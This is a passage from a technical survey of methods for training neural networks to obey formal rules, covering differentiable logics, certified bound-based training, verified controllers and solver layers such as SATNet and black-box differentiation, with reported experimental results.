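Image experiments usually let every input vary by the same small amount around a training example. That suits pixels better than a firm's accounts, where earnings and debt need different ranges. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow et al., 2025) allows a separate range for each input and tests this on handwritten digits and a controller for a gliding drone. Flinkow and Monahan report results for the rule that the drone must pitch up if it is just above its intended path and diving fast. The network trained on data alone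 never obeyed the rule. With DL2, the search found no violation in 95.31% of cases, but the error in the controller's ordinary predictions more than tripled.

### Satisfying a rule by making its premise false

Many rules have the form "if A, then B", which a network can satisfy by wrongly treating A as false. Suppose the bank requires that loans to high-risk firms be secured, and the network predicts both whether a firm is high-risk and whether its loan is secured. For one firm, it gives "high-risk" a truth of 0.6 and "secured" a truth of 0.2. A common fuzzy translation scores "if A, then B" as 1 − A + A × B, which is 0.52 here. The slope is 0.6 for "secured" and −0.8 for "high-risk", so the quickest way to improve the score is to lower the truth of "high-risk". The network then satisfies the rule by misclassifying high-risk borrowers.

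Semantic loss has the same weakness, because the probability that the rule holds for two independent outputs is also 1 − A + A × B. Only the ordinary prediction loss counteracts the shortcut, and it requires data labelled with the firm's true risk.

Blocking the gradient to the premise would be too crude, because it would also block valid reasoning. If a loan is known to be unsecured, for example, it is valid to conclude that the firm is not high-risk. Van Krieken and colleagues, whose analysis Flinkow and colleagues discuss in their 2024 comparison, argue that learning needs this backward inference more often than the forward one, because training data contain many more negative examples than positive ones. The Gödel translation of "if A, then B" never sends a gradient to the premise, so it prevents both the shortcut and the valid inference.

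Where possible, it is safer to take the premise from the data. Fischer and colleagues require that if an image's *label* is "car", the network must score "truck" above "dog". The network cannot change the label, so it can satisfy the rule only by making the conclusion true. For rules whose premise is itself a prediction, Li, Liu and colleagues attach extra variables to the logical connectives in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2022). These variables represent how a formula is being satisfied, and are learned together with the network.

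### Comparing the logics in practice

The theoretical differences between the logics predict little about their performance. Flinkow and colleagues redesigned their experiments to make their 2024 comparison fairer. They trained on violations found by search, because the original data often contained too few, and adjusted the weight on the logical loss automatically during training.

In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan report one such test on German traffic signs. The rule was that the total probability of each group of related signs, such as all speed limits, must be either very high or very low. Training on data alone gave 22.15% compliance. The Gödel logic, which uses the minimum, did best at 99.39%, even though it lacks shadow-lifting. DL2 reached 84.12%, and three other fuzzy logics ranged from 74.54% to 90.06%.

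All five logics reduced accuracy, from 56.73% to between 28.00% and 34.76%. The rule may be partly responsible, because a network can satisfy it by confidently predicting the wrong group. Flinkow and colleagues concluded that no logic is best for every task.

### Verification after training

In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine Learning via Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used a formal verifier to test whether a compliance rate of 99% or more means that a network has learned the rule. Their rule required a network's outputs for a handwritten digit to stay roughly the same when each pixel changes by up to a given radius. They trained networks at a radius of 0.4, then tried to prove the rule at three radii for 500 randomly chosen test images.

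| Training | No violation found by search | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 | Proved at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.68% | 0.68% (3 of 444) | 0% (0 of 500) | 0% (0 of 500) |
| DL2 | 100% | 92.98% (384 of 413) | 55.29% (183 of 331) | 20.51% (73 of 356) |
| Fuzzy logic | 100% | 92.70% (368 of 397) | 52.16% (157 of 301) | 9.22% (27 of 293) |

The search found no violations for either network trained with a logic, but at the training radius of 0.4 the verifier proved the rule for only about a fifth of the images counted with DL2 and a tenth with the fuzzy logic. The true shares may be lower, because most of the percentages leave out some of the 500 images without explanation. Measured against all 500, the proofs cover 14.6% for DL2 and 5.4% for the fuzzy logic. Training with a logic still clearly helped, since the verifier could prove almost no cases for the network trained on data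 alone. Accuracy fell only from 96.50% to 93.07% with DL2 and to 94.87% with the fuzzy logic.

Sometimes verification is inconclusive. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a small network to find the centre of a track made of Lego plates in images from a robot car's camera. They used the Gödel logic to keep its output stable under small changes to the image, and measured compliance rose sharply. When they tried to prove compliance, three verifiers stopped with errors, at least two of them because they did not support the network's design, and a fourth returned "unknown". A fifth tool could only estimate the range of possible outputs. For a sample image 112 pixels wide, with changes of up to 0.001 to the normalised input, it placed the centre of the track between pixels 8 and 107, compared with 9 and 107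 for the network trained without the rule. With changes of up to 0.01, the range covered the whole image for both networks. Such estimates can be very loose, so these wide ranges do not show whether either network complied with the rule.

### Logics designed with verification in mind

DL2's loss is flat wherever a rule already holds, which may explain part of the gap between measured and proved compliance. For a debt ratio of 2.9, max(2.9 − 3, 0) is 0 and has no slope, so training does not push the ratio further below 3 to create a safety margin. Many experiments also search for violations by maximising this loss, and the search has no gradient to follow from a compliant starting point.

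Flinkow and Monahan replace max(a − b, 0) with a smooth version, ln(1 + e^(a − b)). At a ratio of 2.9 its slope is about 0.48, so training continues to push the ratio down after it meets the cap. On the task of identifying the faces of a die, proved compliance with this version was 91.2% at the largest disturbance size, where DL2's fell to 1.5%, and 100% at the two smaller sizes. Accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 82.6% with DL2 and 85.8% without any rule. The loss is also no longer zero when the rule holds, so its value alone does not show whether the network complies.

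Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, develop this idea into a full logic. One of its ways of joining two losses a and b with "and" is

(1/p) × ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

where p is an adjustable hardness. For the losses 0.06 and 0.1, a hardness of 10 gives a result of 0.151, and the two clauses receive 40% and 60% of the gradient. At a hardness of 100, the result is very close to the larger loss, 0.1, and the worse clause receives 98%. The formula thus moves smoothly from sharing the gradient between clauses to concentrating it on the worst one. Of the three properties in Varnai and Dimarogonas's theorem, it gives up the one about repetition, since joining a loss to itself adds (ln 2)/p. That error shrinks as p grows.

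In their tests, this logic had the highest rate of proved compliance for every rule. One rule allowed mistakes within a group of clothing or footwear but not between the groups, and the verifier proved it for 97.4% of test cases, compared with 31.0% for DL2. Another rule required the classification to stay correct under small disturbances. The verifier proved it for 46.0% of cases with handwritten digits and 23.2% with pictures of clothing, compared with at most 10.4% for DL2 and 0% for the fuzzy logics. The 46.0% is uncertain, with a reported spread of plus or minus 23.2 percentage points.

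### Mismatches between training and verification

A proof is of little use if the verifier checks a different rule from the one used in training. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues point out that developers usually write each rule three times: as a loss for training, as a query for a verifier, and as a statement in a proof assistant, which is software for proving facts about the rest of the system. Developers rely only on informal judgement to make sure the three versions agree.

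The example is a simulated car that has to stay on a road in a crosswind. Its controller is a small network that receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. A preliminary step rescales the readings from the range −4 to 4 metres into the range 0 to 1 before the network receives them. In the verifier's query, the position limits of −3.25 and 3.25 metres therefore become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the limits of −1.25 and 1.25 become 2.75 and 5.25. An engineer who knows the road could not easily spot a mistake in these numbers.

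Vehicle is a language in which the developer writes the rule once, in metres. Its compiler translates the rule into a loss in DL2 or one of several fuzzy logics, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for the proof assistant Agda. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the loss and the queries express the same property in a general sense. Vehicle also records a fingerprint of the verified network, so a proof is no longer accepted if the network changes.

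Vehicle treats a network's numbers as exact, while real networks use rounded numbers of between 4 and 32 bits. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Vehicle rejects some rules that a loss function could handle. Even when the loss and the query agree, the network may not comply. Daggitt and colleagues state that training with a differentiable logic does not guarantee compliance, and that how to guarantee it is still an open problem.

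### Low loss and correctness by construction

Training with a logical loss makes violations less likely, but the network can still produce them. The method therefore does not strictly make networks "correct by construction", which several of these studies describe as their aim. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the traffic-sign study.

A low loss is evidence of compliance only if the logic is sound. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls a logic sound if a low loss guarantees that the network meets its specification, and complete if every network that meets the specification has a correspondingly low loss. DL2 has both properties for a single input when the loss is exactly zero. However, the loss reported in training is an average over many inputs, and it is rarely zero. If 10,000 firms have an average loss of 0.0005 under the debt cap, one firm may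 exceed its permitted ratio by 5 while all the others comply, or every firm may exceed its ratio by 0.0005.

Even an average of exactly zero covers only the firms in the sample and whatever a search around them finds. The largest violation the search finds is only a lower bound on the worst one, so training can reduce it while the true worst case stays high. A guarantee needs an upper bound that no violation in the region can exceed. Flinkow and colleagues say they will focus next on training against such certified bounds.

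## Differentiable bounds on everything a network can output, from 2018

Some verifiers compute a certified bound, a limit that the network's output cannot exceed for any input in a given region. The bound may be much higher than the largest actual output, but it is quick enough to recompute at every training step and is built from operations that have gradients. Training can therefore lower the bound until it satisfies the rule, which proves that the network obeys the rule throughout the region.

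### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method of this kind is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, trace to several papers from 2018. It replaces every number in the network with an interval, from the lowest possible value to the highest, and carries the intervals from layer to layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in terms of an interval's centre μ and radius r. A layer that multiplies by weights W and adds constants b produces

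μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| stands for the weights without their minus signs. A minus sign flips an interval but doesn't shrink it, so the uncertainties add up. The ReLU never falls when its input rises, so IBP just applies it to both ends of the interval.

Take the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

on inputs from 0 to 2, an interval with centre 1 and radius 1. The first layer computes x, which lies between 0 and 2, and x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU leaves the first interval alone and turns the second into 0 to 1. The last layer subtracts the second from the first. The centre becomes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the radius 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so IBP places the output between −1 and 2.

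The true range is 0 to 1, because f rises with x up to x = 1 and then stays level as both terms grow at the same rate. IBP misses this because it treats the two terms as independent. An output of 2 would require the first term to be 2, which happens only at x = 2, and the second to be 0, which happens only when x is at most 1. IBP therefore cannot prove the rule "f is at most 1.5", although the rule is true. Bounds that satisfy a rule prove that the network obeys it for every input in the region, but if the bounds don't satisfy the rule, the network may or may not obey it.

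### Training on the bound

Suppose the bank's one-weight network, which lends w × E, must respect the debt cap for every firm with earnings of 9 to 10 million and debt of 20 to 22 million. The largest loan is 10w, the largest existing debt is 22, and the lowest cap is 3 × 9 = 27. IBP's bound on the violation is

22 + 10w − 27

which is 0.8 million at w = 0.58. Unlike a verdict, this has a slope in w, namely 10, so gradient descent lowers w. At w = 0.5 the bound reaches 0, which proves that the network complies for every firm in the region.

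But the network's loans are now smaller than they could be, because IBP combines the loan of a firm that earns 10 million with the cap of a firm that earns 9 million, and no firm has both. The true worst case is 22 + 9w − 27, which reaches 0 at a w of about 0.556. The loose bound therefore makes every loan about a tenth smaller than permitted. In larger networks, the same effect reduces accuracy.

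For networks that choose between classes, the bound enters the usual loss. Such a network gives each class a score and picks the highest. IBP supplies the smallest possible margin between the correct class's score and each of the others, and the loss computed from these margins, L_ver, can never be lower than the true worst-case loss in the region. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe how the original method combined it with the ordinary loss L:

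κ × L + (1 − κ) × L_ver

During training, κ decreases from 1 towards 0 while the region around each example grows to its full size. Training was unstable without this gradual transition, which originally took hundreds of passes through the data.

### Splitting the inputs

Bounds get tighter when the region shrinks. On inputs from 0 to 1, the second ReLU in f is always 0, and IBP gives the exact range of 0 to 1. On inputs from 1 to 2, it gives 0 to 2, which is too loose to prove the rule "f is at most 1.5". Splitting that interval at 1.5 gives bounds of 0.5 to 1.5 on each half. The bounds on all three pieces now satisfy the rule, and the pieces cover the whole region, so splitting proves the rule for every input from 0 to 2 without changing the network.

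Splitting requires many pieces when the network has little margin. Above x = 1, a piece of width d has an upper bound of 1 + d. Proving that f is at most 1.1 therefore takes ten pieces between 1 and 2, and no finite number of pieces can prove that f is at most 1, even though this is true. The number of inputs matters even more. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, which is manageable, but a small colour picture has thousands of inputs.

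*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020; first posted in 2019) made splitting the input region part of training. In each round, the algorithm bounds the violation on every piece of the region and adds up the bounds. It takes a gradient step to reduce this total together with the ordinary prediction loss. It then halves the pieces with the largest bounds, each along the input that seems to contribute most to the violation.

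One example is a network that decides whether a car should report or ignore an object on its radar. It must score "report" above "ignore" for anything ahead that is stationary or approaching. With the initial weights, the IBP upper bound on the lead of "ignore" is 11.875 points, while the true maximum is 6.375. Halving both input ranges lowers the largest bound to 9.125. After 11 rounds, with 76 pieces, the bound on the violation is 0.

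The main experiments used DeepPoly, which gives tighter bounds than IBP. It bounds each neuron by straight lines, and so keeps track of how neurons depend on the same input. In the example of f, ReLU(x − 1) is never below x − 1, so f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, without any splitting. But DeepPoly chooses its lines by a fixed rule, which doesn't always pick the best one.

Lin and colleagues tested ART on the aircraft networks that Reluplex had examined. Of the 45 networks, 36 violated at least one of their safety properties.

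| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Yes | 100% | 96.10% |
| 36 unsafe | No | 94.44% | 94.45% |
| 9 already safe | Yes | 100% | 96.25% |
| 9 already safe | No | 88.89% | 94.29% |

Training took about 69 seconds per network with splitting and 58 without. The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a retrained network agreed with the original one on randomly sampled inputs. Retraining is meant to change some of the unsafe networks' outputs, so the nine safe networks are a better guide to lost accuracy. On those, ART changed just under 4% of the advice on average.

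### What "by construction" means in ART

Lin and colleagues call their networks correct by construction because the algorithm returns a network only when the bound on the total violation is exactly 0 and the prediction loss is acceptable. Any network it returns therefore comes with a proof for the stated region and properties. This is the third grade of assurance, a trained network proved compliant in a region. It is not compliance by construction in the strict sense, because nothing in the network's design rules out a violation.

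The bound is also not guaranteed to reach 0. In a second test, a network had to predict whether two vehicles would collide, subject to 500 properties. The original network satisfied 328 of them. ART proved 481 after 100 rounds and then stopped improving, while the network's accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%. The other 19 properties remained unproved, and the algorithm never met its condition for returning a network.

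### Bounds on where a vehicle can go

Some rules apply to a whole sequence of decisions. A cruise controller has to reach a suitable distance from the car in front without ever getting too close, and each command affects the situation it faces when choosing the next one. Verifiers for such systems compute a *reachable set*, a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach from any permitted starting point over a period of time. If this set doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the controller is safe for that period.

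Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Design-while-Verify*, used existing verifiers of this kind, which provide no gradients. They replaced the verdict with a distance d. When the reachable set is clear of the unsafe region, d is the gap between them; when the two overlap, d is the size of the overlap with a minus sign. A second distance measures progress towards the goal. To find out how d depends on the controller's parameters θ, they change the parameters by a small amount p in both directions and run the verifier each time:

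slope ≈ (d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p

Unlike a verdict, the distance changes gradually, so the estimate is useful even when the controller is far from safe.

The method found a verified cruise controller in about 60 rounds of roughly 6 seconds each. For an oscillating system with a neural network as its controller, it needed 9 to 12 rounds, but each took 72 to 516 seconds, depending on the verifier. Wang and colleagues compared the method with two standard reinforcement-learning methods on three systems. Only one of the six controllers produced by the standard methods passed verification. One of the others stayed out of the unsafe region in all 500 simulated runs, but its verification was inconclusive.

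Even a successful run may prove less than the designer asked for, because the proof that the system reaches its goal covers only the starting points where the verifier can confirm it. For the oscillator, one version of the method proved that the system reaches its goal from 60% of the permitted starting region.

Estimating slopes by differences requires running the verifier repeatedly, and the number of runs can grow with the number of parameters. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) avoids this by computing the reachable set with CROWN, which is mathematically identical to DeepPoly. CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so one backward pass gives the slope for every weight. Training a controller for the oscillator took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for the difference method.

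They then trained a controller to steer a unicycle model, a simple vehicle controlled by its speed and turning rate, past two obstacles to a goal. The network reached the goal in 24 steps, and the bounds stayed clear of both obstacles throughout. A simpler linear controller also avoided the obstacles in simulated runs, but its bounds overlapped one of them, so there was no proof that it would always avoid them. The largest test used a quadrotor model with three coordinates of position and three of velocity. Over 20 steps, none of the reachable sets touched an obstacle.

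One term in the loss penalises the size of the reachable sets. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two unicycle controllers, one with a large weight on this term and one with a small weight. The controllers behaved almost identically, but the one trained with the large weight had much tighter bounds. Training can therefore make a network easier to verify without noticeably changing its behaviour.

The loss mixes safety with other aims, so a low loss does not prove that the quadrotor is safe. Its training ended at a loss of 2,382, and the evidence for its safety is that the final bounds miss the obstacles. Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that training with such penalties may leave the specification unmet. The proofs also apply to equations of motion, so a proof for a real quadrotor in gusty wind would need a model that includes the wind.

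### The cost in accuracy

Most research on training with bounds, called certified training, concerns image classifiers. The usual rule is that the network must still classify an image correctly when every colour value changes by up to a given amount. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which a verifier proves this. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

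The leading methods no longer train on the bound alone. MTL-IBP minimises

α × L_ver + (1 − α) × L_adv

where L_adv is the loss at the worst input that a search has found. L_ver is at least as high as the true worst-case loss and L_adv is at most as high, so a mixture can come closer than either. A rival method, SABR, applies IBP to a small box around the worst input found instead of the whole region. Neither of these losses is a sound bound, so the proof has to come from a verifier that runs after training.

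Kaulen and colleagues retuned the main methods with the same budget for each. Where they report two settings, the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are sets of small photographs with 10 and 200 classes respectively, and a "step" is one unit on the colour scale from 0 to 255.

| Images and permitted change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
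|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 30% of the scale | IBP | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.66% | 93.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 step | IBP | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The newer method is clearly better when the permitted change is small. But when the permitted change is 8 steps, which is still hard for a person to notice, it certifies no more images than the 2018 method. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress on larger changes has stalled.

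Even these figures are too favorable, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the same images they used for testing. This is usual in the field, though they call it "clearly problematic". When they tuned on separate CIFAR-10 images, the results were worse for every method at 2 steps and almost always worse at 8. The proofs are also slow. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks for the 2-step test took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing the comparison between the best settings.

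Certified networks are less accurate on ordinary inputs than networks of the same design trained only on inputs found by search, according to De Palma (2026) in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. At 2 steps on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy was 81.55% for the certified network and 88.23% for the other, a gap of about 7 points. At 8 steps it was 55.13% against 78.16%, a gap of about 23 points. The gap relative to ordinary training is probably larger, because training on searched inputs usually lowers accuracy too.

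In return, the verifier proved the 2-step rule for 64.4% of a 500-image sample with the certified network, compared with 1.2% with the other network. Yet a strong attack had failed to fool the other network on 73.26% of all test images.

De Palma's own method tries to reduce the loss of accuracy by using the more accurate network as a teacher. It trains the certified network both to reproduce the teacher's internal features and to tighten its own bounds. At 2 steps this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8 steps only ordinary accuracy clearly improved. On a reduced version of ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide, the method reached 28.62% ordinary and 14.12% certified accuracy at 1 step, which is far too low for practical use.

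### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Methods with tighter bounds than IBP's usually don't train better networks, even though IBP's bounds are among the loosest available. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network for handwritten digits with several methods. IBP reached 86.8% certified accuracy, while CROWN, the tightest of them, reached 70.2%. hBox, whose bounds are provably never looser than IBP's, reached 83.7%.

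Jovanović and colleagues prove that this could not happen with a perfect optimiser. On any given network, a strictly tighter method certifies every example that a looser one does, so the best network it can achieve is at least as good. The problem must therefore lie in how gradient descent finds the weights. They identify two causes: the losses from some tight methods are discontinuous, and some are very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

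The earlier example shows how a discontinuity arises. Replace the constant 1 in f with an adjustable weight c:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − c)

When the input of a ReLU can be positive or negative, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by its input if the input's interval extends further above 0 than below, and by 0 otherwise. For x from 0 to 2 and c = 0.99, x − c runs from −0.99 to 1.01, so CROWN uses x − c as the lower bound and obtains the exact maximum of f, 0.99. With c = 1.01, the interval runs from −1.01 to 0.99, so CROWN uses 0 and the upper bound on f jumps to 2.

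Under the rule "f is at most 1.5", the bound on the violation is 0 at c = 0.99 and 0.5 at c = 1.01, and its slope in c is 0 at both. A solver's verdict has the same defect, which this method was meant to avoid. IBP gives 2 in both cases, which is looser but has no jump.

If jumps and sensitivity are to blame, smoothing the loss should help. Balauca and colleagues smooth it by averaging it over many small random changes to the weights. In the example, when c is slightly above 1, some of these changes bring it below 1, where the violation disappears. This happens more often as c gets lower, so the average falls steadily and has a useful slope. The size of the changes matters. In one of their tests, a standard deviation of 0.000001 was too small to remove a bad local minimum, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

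In their main illustration, ordinary gradient descent gave 91.23% certified accuracy with IBP and 90.04% with DeepPoly. With smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 91.88% and IBP fell to 90.46%. This supports the explanation, since DeepPoly, the tighter method, does better than IBP once the loss is smooth. But the gain over IBP without smoothing is only 0.65 points, and practice has barely changed. IBP is still at the core of all the recent leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

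## Solvers inside the network with substitute gradients, 2019 to 2023

Logical losses and certified bounds shape a network during training, but the finished network has to follow the rule on its own. The alternative is to keep a solver inside the network as its last layer. The earlier layers read the facts from an image or a text, and the solver computes the answer from them. At a bank, for example, the earlier layers could read a firm's earnings and debt from scanned accounts, and the solver could compute the largest loan that the cap permits.

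The training data often contain only the scans and the correct loans. Without a label for each figure, the bank cannot train the reading part separately, so training has to use the error in the loan to work out which figure the network misread. Gradient descent normally does this by passing slopes back through each layer in turn, but an exact solver has no useful slope because its output stays constant and then jumps as its inputs change. SATNet replaces the solver with a smooth approximation. Black-box differentiation runs the exact solver a second time on altered inputs, and SMTLayer uses Z3's unsatisfiable cores or MaxSMT solutions to choose which inputs to change.

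### SATNet

Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, started from MaxSAT, the version of MaxSMT that has only true-or-false variables and no arithmetic. They replace each variable with an arrow of length 1 in a space of several dimensions. One fixed arrow, t, stands for "true", and the angle between t and a variable's arrow v gives the probability that the variable is true:

P = arccos(−v · t) / π

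This is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions.

A matrix S holds a weight for each variable in each clause. For each clause, the layer multiplies the arrows by their weights and adds them up. It looks for the arrows that minimize the total squared length of these sums. This minimization is a semidefinite relaxation, a standard way of turning a yes-or-no problem into a smooth one. To solve it, the layer takes each unknown arrow in turn and points it directly away from a weighted sum of the others, until the arrows stop moving.

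A single clause that gives both labels a weight of 1 can express the rule that exactly one of "secured" and "unsecured" must apply to a loan, because the sum of two arrows is shortest when they point in opposite directions. If the network gives "secured" a probability of 0.8, the layer gives "unsecured" 0.2. If the first falls to 0.79, the second rises to 0.21, so the output has a slope. When the sum includes more arrows, its direction also changes gradually with the weights, which gives the weights slopes too. Wang, Donti and colleagues derive exact formulas for all these slopes, which are true gradients of the relaxed problem but not of the original one.

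Because its weights are trainable, SATNet can learn rules that nobody has written down. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3-by-3 block of a 9-by-9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9. Wang, Donti and colleagues trained SATNet on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions without giving it the rules. It solved 98.3% of 1,000 new puzzles, while the better of two conventional networks solved 15.1%. They then scrambled the puzzles to hide the layout of the grid while keeping the logic. SATNet again solved 98.3%, and the conventional networks solved none.

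When a rule already exists in writing, as a debt cap does, learning it from examples is worse than giving it to a solver directly. SATNet, which learns the rules of Sudoku from examples, fails on 1.7% of puzzles, while an ordinary solver given the rules solves them all. SATNet also stores what it learns as weights, which a lawyer could not read as a formula.

In visual Sudoku, the puzzle is a grid of handwritten digits. A convolutional network reads each cell and passes its readings to the SATNet layer. Together they solved 63.2% of new puzzles. Wang, Donti and colleagues put the best achievable result at 74.7%, the chance that the network reads every given digit in a puzzle correctly. This is 0.992 to the power of 36.2, because the network reads 99.2% of digits correctly and a puzzle has 36.2 given digits on average.

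### Symbol grounding

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023, first presented in 2020) found that SATNet had not learned to link images to the symbols that a logical system uses, which is known as the symbol grounding problem, because the training program had been supplying the correct digits. The visual result had seemed to show that a network could learn what digits look like and how Sudoku works at the same time, from solved puzzles alone.

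SATNet's loss compared all 81 cells with the solution, including those given in the puzzle. This makes no difference in text Sudoku, because SATNet copies the given digits and they are always right. In visual Sudoku, the copied digits are the network's predictions from the images, so comparing them with the solution effectively provides a label for every image. When Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, accuracy stayed at 97.6% on text Sudoku but fell to 0% on visual Sudoku.

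Even with the leaked labels, 8 of 10 training runs from different random starting points failed completely. In the two that worked, the SATNet layer began to learn the puzzle only after the network had learned to classify digits. Training the digit classifier separately would have been simpler.

Chang and colleagues also devised a much easier test, in which the network is given one digit and the solver layer only has to learn which of ten outputs belongs to which digit. Some configurations of SATNet did no better than chance. Others reached 99%, but only with careful settings, such as making the image-reading layers learn more slowly than the SATNet layer. Having a gradient therefore does not guarantee that training will find the right readings.

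Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, answered both criticisms. They traced the failed runs to the implementation, including a bug in the code that computes the gradients. They also found a way to train without labels for the given digits:

1. A separate program sorts the images into nine groups by appearance, without any information about which digit each group represents.
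2. The SATNet layer learns the rules using the groups as symbols. This is possible because renaming the digits does not change the rules of Sudoku.
3. The labels of the empty cells, which training still uses, reveal which group corresponds to which digit.

The resulting system solved 64.8% of puzzles, almost as many as the 66.5% that the corrected SATNet solved with the leaked labels.

This moves much of the difficulty into the sorting step. Topan and colleagues found that at least 88% of the images had to be in the right group, and four of ten sorting runs fell below that. Handwritten digits are also unusually easy to sort by appearance. In a set of accounts, a figure for debt looks like a figure for earnings, and a reader can tell them apart only by their position and the words next to them.

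### Black-box differentiation

SATNet can give a wrong answer even when the network recognizes every input correctly, because it solves only an approximation of the problem. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) keeps the exact solver and changes only the backward pass. The solver takes a list of weights w from the network and returns the option y that minimizes w · y. The options can be any finite set, such as routes or schedules, under any constraints.

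Let L be the loss. The backward pass has three steps:

w′ = w + λ × dL/dy

y′ = the solver's answer for the costs w′

gradient for w = −(y − y′) / λ

The first step raises the penalty for whatever made the answer worse and lowers the penalty for whatever would have improved it. The solver then runs again, and the difference between its two answers serves as the gradient.

Suppose a network estimates from a map that two roads have costs of 4 and 5. The solver picks the first, y = (1, 0), but the second was correct. If the loss counts the wrong entries of y, its slope is +1 for the first road and −1 for the second. With λ = 1, the altered costs are 5 and 4, so the solver picks the second road, y′ = (0, 1). The gradient is (−1, 1), so gradient descent raises the first road's estimated cost and lowers the second's.

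With λ = 0.4, the altered costs are 4.4 and 4.6. The solver picks the first road again, so the two answers are the same and the gradient is zero. The step size λ must therefore be large enough to change the solver's answer.

The true loss is a step function. It is 2 when the second road's estimated cost is higher than the first's and 0 when it is lower. Black-box differentiation replaces this step with a ramp and returns the ramp's slope. The ramp starts at 0 where the two estimates are equal and reaches 2 where the second road's estimate is 2λ higher. Increasing λ widens the ramp, so more wrong estimates receive a slope, but it also makes the ramp flatter and less faithful to the true loss. Vlastelica and colleagues suggest a λ that makes the change in the costs about as large as the costs themselves. They used values of 10 and 20 and found that the exact choice mattered little.

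The method needs only one extra run of the solver per training example, and it worked well in tests. In one test, a network had to find the shortest path across maps from a computer game. It was trained on maps with the shortest path marked, but was never given how much each type of terrain added to a path's length. On grids of 30 by 30 squares, it found a shortest path for 94.0% of new maps. A conventional network got 95.6% of the training maps right but none of the new ones.

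In another test, the network received the flags of 40 countries and had to find the shortest round trip through their capitals. This required it to learn each capital's position on the globe from example trips. It found the shortest trip for 96.7% of new sets of flags. After Vlastelica and colleagues rotated the learned positions to align with the real globe, the positions were off by an average of 58 kilometres.

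The paper also tests an approximate solver for the tours, which matters because exact solvers are often too slow. With 40 countries, only 15.1% of the tours were the shortest possible. The same solver produced the shortest tour only 15.2% of the time when given the true locations of the capitals, so learning the locations more accurately would hardly have improved the result.

The main restriction is that the network's numbers may affect only the costs, not the constraints. In the earlier example of a firm with three possible projects, black-box differentiation could train a network to estimate the value of each project but not the firm's room under the debt cap, because that room determines which combinations of projects the cap permits. An ordinary SMT query has no cost to minimise, so the method does not apply to it directly.

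### Digit addition with SMTLayer

*Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) presents SMTLayer, a network layer designed for SMT queries. It runs Z3 without approximation. The designer writes the formula, which may use any theory the solver supports, and the layer has no trainable weights of its own. The only restriction is that the values passing between the network and the solver must be true or false.

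One of their tasks is to add two handwritten digits when the training labels give only the sum. The network reads each digit as four bits, and the solver returns the sum as five bits. Suppose the images show 3 and 4, so the label is 7, but the network reads the 4 as a 5.

| | First digit | Second digit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 = 0011 | 4 = 0100 | 7 = 00111 |
| Network's reading | 3 = 0011 | 5 = 0101 | 8 = 01000 |
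| If both bits in the core flip | 2 = 0010 | 4 = 0100 | 6 = 00110 |

In the forward pass, the network produces a number for each of the eight bits. A positive number counts as 1 and any other number counts as 0. The magnitude of each number shows how confident the network is. The layer inserts the eight bits into the formula for addition, and Z3 returns 8. If the bits contradicted the formula, the layer would return only zeros.

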